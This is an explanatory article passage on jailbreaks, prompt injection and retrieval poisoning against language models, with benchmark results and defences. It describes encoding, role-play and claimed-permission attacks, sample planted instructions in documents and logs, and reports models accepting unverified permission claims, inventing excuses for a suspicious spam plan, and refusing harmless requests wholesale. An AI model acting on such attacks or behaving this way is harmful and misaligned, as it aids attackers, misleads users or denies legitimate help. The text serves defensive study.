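Base64 helps with both attack and defence. In a jailbreak, the user wants the model to act on the encoded text, and only the model's refusal training can prevent this. In the defence, the model already has a plain-text request to follow, and the encoded text is clearly separate from it. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by style, and encoding removes the style that would make a stranger's command sound like the user's. That would explain why encoding helps with defence, though nobody seems to have tested it.

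The drawback is that models read Base64 badly. Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, tried to keep the protection without the loss. Their method runs the model three times, with the outside text in plain form, in Base64 and in a Caesar cipher. If the task is to choose a label, the software adds up the probabilities from the three runs and picks the highest. If the task needs a written answer, the model gets all three answers and writes a final one. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

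| | Attack success, questions about tables | Attack success, news summaries | Score, multilingual maths | Score, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.8% | 26.0% | 53.1 | 49.6 |
| Base64 only | 1.4% | 5.7% | 5.2 | 14.1 |
| Mixture of encodings | 1.0% | 1.0% | 52.0 | 44.9 |

With Base64 alone, GPT-4o became nearly useless at maths, perhaps because one misread digit can make an answer wrong. The mixture recovered almost all of the lost performance, but it still lowered scores by a few points on most of the nine tasks in the study. A written answer also takes four runs of the model instead of one, although the first three can run at the same time.

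The attacks came from an existing benchmark with 50 attack types, so the results don't show what would happen if attackers adapted to the defence. The method also suits answers better than actions, because an agent working from the plain version could send an email before the software had compared anything.

### Simple encodings in 2026

Base64 is now one of the weaker ways to get past a model's restrictions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* tested it with 150 harmful requests on two open Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. About 21 and 18 percent of the responses scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers removed weights linked to harmful output, the shares fell to 2 and 3 percent. This kind of safeguard may work better against disguised requests because it acts on what the model produces and doesn't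 need to recognize the request.

Smaller models often can't read Base64 at all. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main comparison therefore used look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one, which the models could read. They also sent harmless requests on similar topics in the same disguise, a check that tests of encoded attacks usually leave out. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused, out of 100 of each kind.

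| | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, look-alike | Harmless, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals didn't depend on whether a request was harmful. Looking only at the harmful requests hides this and makes all four look safe. Mistral refused far more harmful requests in disguise than in plain text, which makes sense only if it was reacting to the disguise. Some refusals didn't depend on the letters at all. Tests like this usually put the request inside a template that labels it as encoded, and Llama refused 83 percent of the harmless requests when that template surrounded ordinary letters.

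These models stay cautious when text looks strange, which people in 2023 worried they would not, but they lose much of their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. More training helps only partly. Tülu's developers released versions from successive stages of its training. From the first version to the last, the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in look-alike letters. The disguise narrowed this gap by about 35 points in the first version and 34 in the last.

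Few people use look-alike letters for honest reasons, so refusing all text disguised with them may be acceptable, though Zhang, Xu and colleagues take no position on this. Refusing all Base64 would be a poor policy because ordinary code and web pages often contain it.

Attackers may rarely use encodings anyway. According to the consultancy Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, the security group Cisco Talos reported in August 2026 that it had found no sophisticated encoding in prompt logs recovered from attackers' computers. The attackers had usually just told the model that they had permission.

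More elaborate disguises still work on some products. Also in August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) and Townsend's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reported that encrypted instructions had got past the safeguards of xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. DecipherGuard can decode the three disguises its designers chose, but a capable model can decode many others after the filter has run. A product that relies on scanning incoming text therefore also needs checks on what the model writes and does.

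## Why does role-play work, and how does it compare with the other routes?

A Base64 request hides its meaning from any safeguard that can't decode it, but a role-play request is usually in plain language. Safety training presumably includes plenty of plain-language requests, so mismatched generalization, which explained why Base64 works, explains role-play less well.

### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues attributed role-play's success to what they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a user can write a request that makes these aims conflict. Suppose the user describes a character in detail and lists rules for playing it. A refusal would go against the model's training to follow instructions. It would also go against its training to predict text, because characters in stories seldom step out of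 the story to refuse a request.

The model also chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a refusal becomes unlikely after a few words in character. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with the 32 harmful requests from their Base64 experiment. When the prompt made the answer start with words that a refusal would not naturally follow, GPT-4 answered 7 of the requests, compared with 2 when the opening was neutral.

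Part of the conflict is in the training formula. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, to maximize a quantity that in outline was

$$R - \beta D + \gamma L$$

where $R$ is the rating an answer earns, $D$ measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and $L$ measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the last two count. They keep the model from forgetting how to write, but they also mean that safety is never the only thing training rewards. Wei and colleagues concluded that, to remove the conflict, developers might have to bring human values into the first stage of training.

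Their results for different models fit this explanation. One popular role-play prompt got answers to 31 of the 32 requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 24 from GPT-4. Base64 worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because decoding text takes more ability than playing a character. Claude v1.3 answered none of the role-play requests, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play prompt, so it may have learned to reject the prompt's framing rather than harmful requests.

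*The Assistant Axis* (2026), a more recent study, measured how close a model's internal state was to that of its default assistant persona. In simulated conversations, models drifted away from that persona after a single jailbreak, after slow escalation, or simply because of where the conversation went. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while limiting the drift, the models behaved less harmfully. These were individual case studies, but changing the internal state is better evidence of a cause than only measuring it. If refusal depends partly on the assistant persona, an instruction to play someone else would make the model less likely to refuse.

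### Personas, fiction and claimed permission

Role-play in this broad sense covers several kinds of request. A persona gives the model a character with different rules. Fiction puts the request inside a story, a hypothetical case or a classroom exercise. With claimed permission, the user says the request is legitimate, for example because they own the computer in question or have a manager's approval.

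Competing objectives explain personas and fiction better than they explain claimed permission. A model writing a thriller can still detect that a scene contains usable instructions for making a poison. But when a user says "this is my server," helping might be right if the claim is true, and the model usually lacks the information to check it.

These frames are hard to filter because honest people often use them. Novelists write murderers, teachers invent scam emails for pupils to spot, and security staff try to break into their own employer's network. A filter that blocked every fictional character or every mention of permission would block all of them. It makes more sense to judge what the model is about to produce.

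OpenAI moved its training in this direction with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two requests to an earlier model, o3, for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the one worded slightly more bluntly. Refusal training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intention, although the answer would have been equally dangerous either way.

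The new method scores the answer. One score, $s$, runs from 0 for a severe violation of the safety rules to 1 for full compliance, and another, $h$, measures helpfulness on the same scale. The reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

A detailed answer that is as helpful as possible but clearly dangerous would earn $1 \times 0 = 0$. A bare refusal might earn $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and a safe overview with useful alternatives might earn $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the rules allow, whatever story surrounds the request.

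On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points where the user's intention was unclear and 10 points where it was malicious. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training, but Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in that training. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the old one's. They preferred the new model for helpfulness 53 percent of the time and the old one 30 percent. In that comparison, the new training method improved helpfulness much more than safety. The prompts were a sample of ordinary use, so they provide little evidence about how the model handles people who keep trying to defeat it.

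The frame can still make an acceptable request unacceptable. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even a general overview. Models also still react to wording when they shouldn't. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) kept the task fixed while varying the stated intention, and found that some models changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase.

### Eight techniques against the same bank

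Judging the answer is harder when the model takes actions. Approving a loan is ordinary work for a bank's assistant, and it is wrong only if the customer doesn't qualify. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests such actions in 31 simulated financial workplaces based on real regulatory cases, with databases that the model can change, permission checks and audit logs. It defines 107 vulnerabilities in these workplaces, such as approving a loan above the limit or sending money despite a match on a sanctions list.

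Experts wrote attacks for each vulnerability, language models produced variations, and experts checked the results. Using eight techniques for each of the 107 vulnerabilities gave 856 attacks. An attack succeeded if it triggered the vulnerability, which the researchers judged from the model's replies, its tool calls and the resulting changes in the simulated workplace. In one attack, someone posing as a colleague asked the model to finish approving a loan of 1.5 million yuan for a customer earning 15,000 yuan a month. The limit was 15 times monthly income, or 225,000 yuan, and the model refused.

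The researchers tested ten models. The table gives attack success rates averaged over all ten, with those for the most and least vulnerable models.

| | Average of ten models | Qwen3-Max | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 33.2% | 64.5% | 5.6% |
| Instruction override | 31.2% | 64.5% | 3.7% |
| Hypothetical scenario | 30.9% | 56.1% | 7.5% |
| Emotional pressure | 27.6% | 53.3% | 9.3% |
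| Claimed authority | 25.0% | 43.9% | 4.7% |
| Injected tool commands | 23.4% | 38.3% | 7.5% |
| Gradual escalation | 22.9% | 38.3% | 6.5% |
| Encoding | 21.5% | 41.1% | 8.4% |

Role-play had the highest average success rate and encoding the lowest, but the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of technique. Average success rates differed by at most 12 percentage points across techniques but ranged from 6.7 to 50 percent across models. Instruction override, in which the attacker's text poses as an official system notice, worked 69 times out of 107 on Qwen3-Max and 4 times on Claude Haiku 4.5. Yang, Li and colleagues attribute the Claude models' results to a clearer separation between system instructions and user input, and to a tendency to ask for clarification before acting on ambiguous requests.

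The techniques' success rankings also varied by model. Encoding was the least successful technique on six of the ten models, but it tied for the most successful on Qwen3-235B. On Claude Haiku 4.5, encoding succeeded nine times and role-play six, though that difference is too small to mean much.

The researchers also tested three guard models on the attacks and on 107 legitimate requests:

| | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
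|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks. The two Llama Guards sort text into general categories of harm, and a request to approve a loan rarely fits any of them. That can't be the whole explanation for the guards' poor results, because the researchers gave GPT-OSS-Safeguard a policy written for financial risks and it still missed almost four in five attacks. A guard may need the customer's records as well as the conversation to tell a fraudulent approval from a proper one.

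### Why other tests rank the routes differently

Role-play was also effective in other tests. In October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reported the highest average success rates for role-play with templates and requests wrapped in structured formats. It gave no result for deceptive framing because of a problem with the automatic evaluator.

*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (Pathade, 2025), an earlier comparison, tested more than 1,400 prompts on GPT-4, Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna. Role-play succeeded 89.6 percent of the time, logic traps 81.4 percent, encoding 76.2 percent and multi-turn conversations 68.7 percent. Many of the prompts came from forums and collections where people share jailbreaks, so prompts that had already worked for someone were probably overrepresented. Pathade also sorted existing prompts into categories, whereas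 FinVault applied every technique to the same goals, so Pathade's gap between role-play and encoding may partly reflect what the prompts asked for.

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) ranks the techniques in almost the reverse order. Wang wrote 25 prompts for each of ten techniques and tested them against increasingly strict filters. Against the strictest, obfuscation had the highest success rate, 76 percent, and assigning the model a role had the lowest, 12 percent. But the filters were simulated sets of rules with no language model behind them, so a prompt counted as successful if it got past the filter, whether or not any model would have understood or obeyed it. Wang also reports very high success rates for combined techniques, but calculated them from a formula that adds a bonus for combining.

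| | Role-play | Encoding or obfuscation | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathade | 89.6% | 76.2% | Automatic scoring judged the model's output a violation |
| Yang, Li and colleagues | 33.2% | 21.5% | The attack triggered a vulnerability in a simulated workplace |
| Wang | 12% | 76% | The prompt got past a rule-based filter |

These results are compatible because encoding mainly defeats filters, while role-play mainly works on the model itself. Role-play prompts often contain typical phrases that a rule can look for, but encoded text contains few words that a rule can recognize. A model has to decode the text before it can follow the request, and it can still refuse.

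### Why the rates don't belong in one league table

An attack success rate estimates a probability, and two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published comparisons often fail this test, for instance because they allow different numbers of tries. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

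$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, 392 independent tries give a 98 percent chance that at least one succeeds. One study concluded that a method with a reported success rate of 89 percent was more effective than a rival at 31 percent, although the first method had 392 answers to choose from for each request and the rival had one.

Repeating a request can even work without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The number of tries also matters in FinVault, where it determines which of two Claude models is more resistant. Individual attacks succeeded slightly less often against Claude Haiku 4.5 than against Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 6.7 against 7.4 percent. But when all eight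 techniques were tried, at least one worked on 26 percent of the vulnerabilities for Haiku and 21 percent for Sonnet.

Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests may mean only that the model answered reasonable questions.

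Finally, judges make mistakes. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of attacks really succeed, and that the judge correctly recognizes a share $t$ of the successes but also counts a share $f$ of the failures as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

$$t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose attackers really defeat each of two models half the time. If $t$ is 0.76 and $f$ is 0.16 for the first model's answers, its measured rate is 46 percent. If they are 0.9 and 0.3 for the second's, its measured rate is 60 percent. The first model looks much safer, even though the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. The same can happen with two techniques if one of them tends to produce confused answers that a judge mistakes for harmful ones.

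### What attackers typed

Attackers use whatever works for them, which may not be the techniques researchers chose for benchmarks. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* described prompt logs left by people using AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the hackers had exposed the logs online by accident. The collection therefore leaves out people who kept their logs hidden, and Cisco Talos gives no success rates.

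Most people simply claimed to have permission instead of encoding their requests, and the model usually complied. They often said they owned the target, or that the work was part of a hacking contest or a bug bounty (a programme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems). Some also split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts, or saved their claim in the tool's memory so that it applied to every later session.

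In one case, someone wanted to send test emails to tens of millions of addresses to find out which were still in use. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service named in the messages and called the plan close to phishing. When the sender claimed that the recipients were former users of the service, the model accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objection. It also invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

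Models did sometimes resist. One asked for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement before it would test a company's systems. Another began to object while building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but had already delivered the basic version. One person switched from a model that refused to one without safeguards, which did the work.

The logs also included what looked like a legitimate researcher in a real bug bounty programme, whose instructions listed which systems were in scope and which were off limits. For other bug bounty and security-testing work, Talos found it hard to tell whether people had a client or had made one up to persuade the model. The model usually has less information than Talos did, so permission has to be checked outside the conversation, for example against a company's list of authorized testers.

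## How does a poisoned document reach a model through retrieval?

Unlike a jailbreak, RAG poisoning doesn't require the attacker to talk to the model. The attacker can plant a document where the software will look for information and wait for someone else to ask about the document's subject.

### From document to answer

Suppose a company that sells dishwashers runs a support assistant, and a customer asks how long the warranty lasts. The model probably never learned this company's terms in training, so the software has to look them up.

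During ingestion, before anyone asks a question, the software collects documents such as manuals, policy pages and old support tickets, and extracts their text. It then splits the text into chunks, passages short enough to search and quote separately. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built a test chatbot on about 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia. A separate model, called an encoder, converts each chunk into an embedding, which here is a list of numbers representing a whole passage instead of one token. Passages about similar things get similar lists. The software stores these lists in a vector database, with an index that makes similar ones quick to find.

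When the customer's question arrives, the encoder converts it in the same way, and the search looks for the chunks with the most similar embeddings. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Say the question is (0.6, 0.8), a chunk about warranties is (0.8, 0.6) and a chunk about delivery is (1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives

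$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.96 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.6,$$

so the warranty chunk ranks higher. The software takes the $k$ highest-ranking chunks, often five, and joins them to the question and the operator's instructions. The model reads the resulting string and writes the answer.

The score measures only similarity, so a false chunk about the warranty can rank as high as a true one, whoever wrote it. Yet *RAG security* (Schneider, 2026) describes development teams that spend hours on checks for users' questions and then accept documents unchecked because they count as internal data.

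### Retrieval and influence

Zou and colleagues set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search has to return it for the question the attacker cares about, and it then has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. These can be called retrieval and influence. Since a text that the model never sees can't affect the answer,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

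If the search returns a planted text half the time, and the text works 40 percent of the time when the model sees it, the attack succeeds 20 percent of the time.

*PoisonedRAG* shows that neither condition is enough alone. On questions people had typed into Google, planted texts that the search always returned but that asserted no answer succeeded 3 percent of the time. Texts made with an existing jailbreak method, which the search never returned, succeeded 2 percent of the time, presumably because the model sometimes gave the attacker's wrong answer unaided.

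### Falsehoods and instructions

Someone who wants to mislead the dishwasher company's customers could plant a false statement, such as "The warranty lasts ten years", or an instruction, such as "Refer every warranty question to this phone number". The instruction is an indirect prompt injection that arrives through a search, so defences against injection apply to it.

Those defences do little against the falsehood. A scanner that looks for hidden commands would find none. Even a model that never followed instructions in documents would still tell customers that the warranty lasts ten years, because it is designed to repeat information from the documents.

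A planted falsehood can also fail because other documents contradict it. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on Microsoft 365 Copilot with an invented company. An employee shared a false sales report in the same folders as the real one. Copilot presented both sets of figures with links to both reports, which would have made most readers suspicious. But when the false report also contained instructions about how to treat the other documents, Copilot gave only the false figures.

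Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *Cordon-MAS* that models can detect conflicts in the retrieved evidence and still act on the planted claim. A defence against falsehoods therefore needs some way to decide which documents to trust, and the text alone is often not enough to decide.

Planted instructions have affected commercial products. In August 2024, according to Schneider, researchers disclosed that the search used by Slack's AI assistant could bring a message from a public channel into other people's conversations with the assistant. Instructions in the message could make the assistant build a link that leaked data from the conversation. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace. Slack acknowledged and patched the flaw on the same day, and reported no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

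### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, is the best-known test of planted falsehoods. For each question, the attacker chooses a false answer, for example that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI, and adds five texts to the store. In the stricter version, the attacker can't read the store, use its encoder or query the model. The three main stores held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. Across eight language models, the attack succeeded 88 to 99 percent of the time.

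Five planted texts can outweigh millions of others because the model sees only the $k$ chunks that the search returns, and in these tests $k$ was also five. On average, 89 to 100 percent of the returned chunks were planted, depending on the store, so the model usually had little or no true information to weigh against the false answer. The Wikipedia chatbot, with its 21 million chunks, did no better than systems with smaller stores.

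Retrieving more texts weakened the attack somewhat. With $k$ raised to 50 on one set of questions, planted texts made up about a tenth of what the model read, and the attack still succeeded 41 percent of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. Both findings can be true if most of the other 45 texts were on the same subject but didn't contain the answer.

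Other simple defences were less effective. Rewording each question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97 to 87 percent on the Google questions, and deleting duplicate texts had no effect.

The attacker in these tests knows very little, but has to anticipate the question and be able to write to the store or to something that feeds it. Zou and colleagues suggest public wikis, websites and company insiders as ways in, and cite an earlier estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. The planted texts rarely affected questions the attacker had not chosen, changing at most 0.4 percent of 1,000 answers. That limits the damage but makes the attack hard to notice, since a company that tests its assistant on a sample of ordinary questions would probably see nothing wrong.

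### When the store holds more correct answers

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, May 2025) tested 13 attacks under the same conditions, including two versions of PoisonedRAG. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, PoisonedRAG succeeded 62 percent of the time on the Google questions, compared with 97 percent in the original study. The researchers traced the gap mainly to the language models, because the search still returned nearly all the planted texts.

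They then added either 5 or 30 correct texts to the store for each targeted question. The table gives PoisonedRAG's success rate when the attacker has no access to the encoder.

| Questions from | Original store | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO (Bing searches) | 81% | 30% | 8% |
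| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% |

Adding five texts for each of 100 questions hardly enlarged the stores, since 500 texts is only about 0.02 percent of the Natural Questions store. But it changed how many chunks answered each question. For most of the Google questions, the original store had supplied only one correct text among the top five.

The added texts made both conditions harder to meet. They displaced planted texts from the search results. On a scale where 1 means the search returned every planted text and nothing else, the retrieval score fell from 0.96 to 0.48 with 5 added texts and to 0.19 with 30. The added texts also made the planted texts that were still retrieved less effective. When the researchers raised $k$ in the enlarged stores, the model received more planted texts, but most attacks became no more successful because it also received more correct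 ones.

This is good evidence that redundancy protects a store that already has it, but weaker evidence that a company could add redundancy as a defence. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write the extra texts for the very questions under attack, and a real operator doesn't know which questions those will be. Redundancy can also be uneven, since a company's holiday policy may appear in a dozen documents and the fault code of an old dishwasher in only one. Attackers can also make each planted text more effective. Another attack in the benchmark still succeeded 12 to 44 percent of the time in the stores with 30 added texts per question.

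### A planted instruction in a security log

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested instructions instead of falsehoods. Security teams use language models to summarize logs, which are automatic records of network events. An attacker's activity leaves entries in those logs, so an attacker can get text into them without breaking into anything. In the experiment, one or more log entries contained an instruction to list an attacker's email address in the summary as the follow-up contact.

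The researchers tested five small open models under nine conditions, with 250 runs per condition. The conditions differed in how many logs the store held and in whether the planted text was a single entry, several copies, or an entry disguised as a relevant security event. The instruction worked in 362 of the 2,250 runs, or 16.1 percent.

| Logs in the store | Single entry | Several copies | Disguised entry |
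|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

The 16.1 percent average depends heavily on which conditions the researchers included. The three conditions with 10 logs produced 324 of the 362 successes, so a test with only these small stores would have averaged about 43 percent.

The zero success rates also have different causes. In two conditions, the search never returned the planted entry, so those 500 runs do not show whether a model would have obeyed it. Excluding them, the success rate is 20.7 percent. In two other conditions, the search returned the entry every time, but no model followed it. An operator who saw only the success rates could conclude that the model had resisted an attack that never reached it. A small change to the search might then reveal that the model is vulnerable.

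For six of the conditions, *The blind sentinel* gives the share of runs in which the search returned planted text, and that share is always 0 or 100 percent. Presumably the software was repeating the same search over the same logs. If so, 250 runs are a reasonable sample of the models' behaviour but only one trial of the search, which would explain why the search oddly missed the disguised entry among 50 logs but found it among 100.

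Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B followed the instruction in about 26 percent of their runs, compared with 2.4 percent for Phi-3 Mini. Emerging Evaluations Project warns against choosing a model on this basis, because a model that ignores an attacker's instructions may just be bad at following instructions in general.

Small batches are common in practice. An analyst investigating an incident narrows the search to a few suspicious events, which are likely to include the attacker's entries.

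### Keeping planted text out

The surest way to prevent a poisoned document from being retrieved is to keep it out of the store. Cloud Security Alliance guidance calls for access control on every write to the vector database as well as every read. Restricting writes helps equally against false claims and malicious instructions. For a company handbook that three people maintain, it may be most of the defence needed. But it can't fully protect a store that includes material from outsiders, such as customer emails, web pages or security logs, and it doesn't stop an employee who has write access.

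Where outsiders do contribute documents, the operator can check them on arrival, but the check has to cover the version that the software ingests. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024), an audit of a working RAG application, points out that a web page can change after approval, or carry bad content only around the time of a scheduled ingestion. Schneider recommends scanning for hidden instructions before creating embeddings, but this does not catch falsehoods. Filters that look for unnatural text do poorly against both hidden instructions and falsehoods if the text is fluent. Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity filter could catch most of their planted texts only by also flagging a large share of clean ones. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites a detector that missed up to about 96 percent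 of planted documents when the attack was adapted to it.

Researchers have studied attacks on the store far more than defences of it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 papers mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. It counted 42 attacks that begin by putting something into the store, but only 4 defences that begin there. Most of the other defences act during or after the search, or keep private documents confidential.

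### Records of origin

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. RAND's *Data Provenance* notes that tracking usually starts at ingestion. In a RAG system, each chunk should carry its source, author and date, because nobody can recover these details from the embeddings once the software has split the document and mixed its chunks with millions of others.

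Software can use provenance to exclude unvetted sources from the search or rank them lower, which makes a poisoned document less likely to be retrieved. It can also show the sources with the answer, as Copilot did when it linked to the two sales reports. This can reduce the document's influence, though more on the reader than on the model. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that planted instructions could also suppress the links, so the software should attach them itself instead of relying on the model.

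A record of where a document came from doesn't show that its statements are true, because a trusted author can be wrong and an attacker can use a trusted author's account.

### Access rights

Many RAG systems hold documents that only some users may read. The software can search all of them and then discard what the user isn't allowed to see, or it can search only the permitted documents. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which searching all documents first exposed unauthorized text in 86.1 percent of basic queries. In other studies they cite, enforcing permissions inside the database eliminated leaks between customers.

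These results concern confidentiality, but the same control also limits poisoning. If two companies share a vector database and the software keeps their documents apart, a text planted by someone at one company can't reach the other's assistant. The control doesn't protect against poisoned documents that the user is allowed to read, such as the false report that the employee in the Copilot experiment had shared with the victim.

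### Redundancy

One way to limit a planted document's influence is to have the model answer from each retrieved chunk separately and then combine the answers. The search may still retrieve the planted text, but answers based on correct documents can outvote it.

But an attacker can win the vote by planting most of the retrieved chunks. If the search returns five chunks and three are planted, the false answer wins. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a design with checks at ingestion, retrieval and generation, is explicitly limited in this way. Its last two checks recover the correct answer only while planted texts are a minority of those retrieved. In the original PoisonedRAG tests, nearly all the retrieved texts were planted. Redundancy therefore depends on controls over who can add or change documents. Counting independent sources instead of chunks would also help, because a contributor with five documents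 would get only one vote. This needs reliable records of origin, or the attacker can pose as five contributors.

Voting works best for short factual answers. If a poisoned document contains an instruction to add a phone number, no correct text in the store contradicts it. A summary of 20 documents also has no single answer to vote on.

### Removing a bad source

An assistant can keep using a poisoned document after it is deleted from the company's files, because the chunks and embeddings are separate copies that the search can return until the software updates the index. Trail of Bits called this kind of problem "data poisoning through source material deletion" and rated it high severity because the wrong answers would be hard to detect without going through the database by hand. In the Copilot tests, a deleted report kept affecting answers for about 40 seconds, and text removed from a report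 that still existed did so for about 75 seconds. A system that updates its index weekly could have the same problem for days.

Even deleting an entry from the vector database may only hide it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts in ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleted 500. Ordinary searches no longer returned the deleted texts, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file. A common type of index in FAISS, another widely used tool, had no delete function. The researchers were concerned about privacy, because someone with access to the disk could reconstruct parts of the deleted texts. For poisoning, hiding an entry is enough as long as every search excludes it. Rebuilding the index from the remaining clean documents removes that uncertainty, and the poisoned document can then return only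 if someone restores an old backup or the software ingests the bad source again.

The operator also has to find everything the poisoned document influenced. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how an employee might ask Copilot for the sales figures, receive the false ones and put them in a new report. Copilot then indexes that report as the work of an honest employee. Deleting the original document leaves the false figures in the new report, which the operator could trace only with a record of which documents went into which answers.

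## What does each layer of safeguards do, and what does it cost?

Controls on a document store keep planted text away from the model, but products also need safeguards for text that gets through and for users who type the attack themselves. In the earlier example, a user asks an office assistant to summarize the morning's email, and a stranger has planted an instruction in it to forward the latest sales figures. The assistant can also read the company's files and send messages.

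Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk from such an assistant into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. For a single attack, that gives

$$\text{expected damage} = P(\text{attack fools the model}) \times \text{damage when it does}.$$

Screening, marking and training lower the probability that an attack succeeds, while output checks, tool limits, human approval and monitoring limit the damage if it does. Halving either the probability or the damage per successful attack halves the average damage, but only a limit on damage changes the worst case. If one email in 100 fools the model and a stranger sends 500, at least one will almost certainly work, and the leak will be as bad as it would have been without the safeguard. A rule that stops the assistant from sending files applies to all 500 emails, including any that fool the model.

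### Screening the input

The software can check text before the model reads it. If a guard model flags the stranger's email, the software can leave it out and summarize the rest.

Screening takes little compute because the model never has to answer a blocked request. But the guard has to predict the model's response from the prompt alone. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 2 caught only 71.6 percent of the jailbreak prompts that one automated method produced against a large Llama 3 model. They had very small models write draft answers, then gave the guard the prompt and the drafts together. This helps because a prompt that jailbreaks a large model often gets a harmful answer from a small one too. With the drafts, the guard missed fewer attacks than with prompts alone, and it finished 97 percent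 sooner than a guard that waited for the large model's answer.

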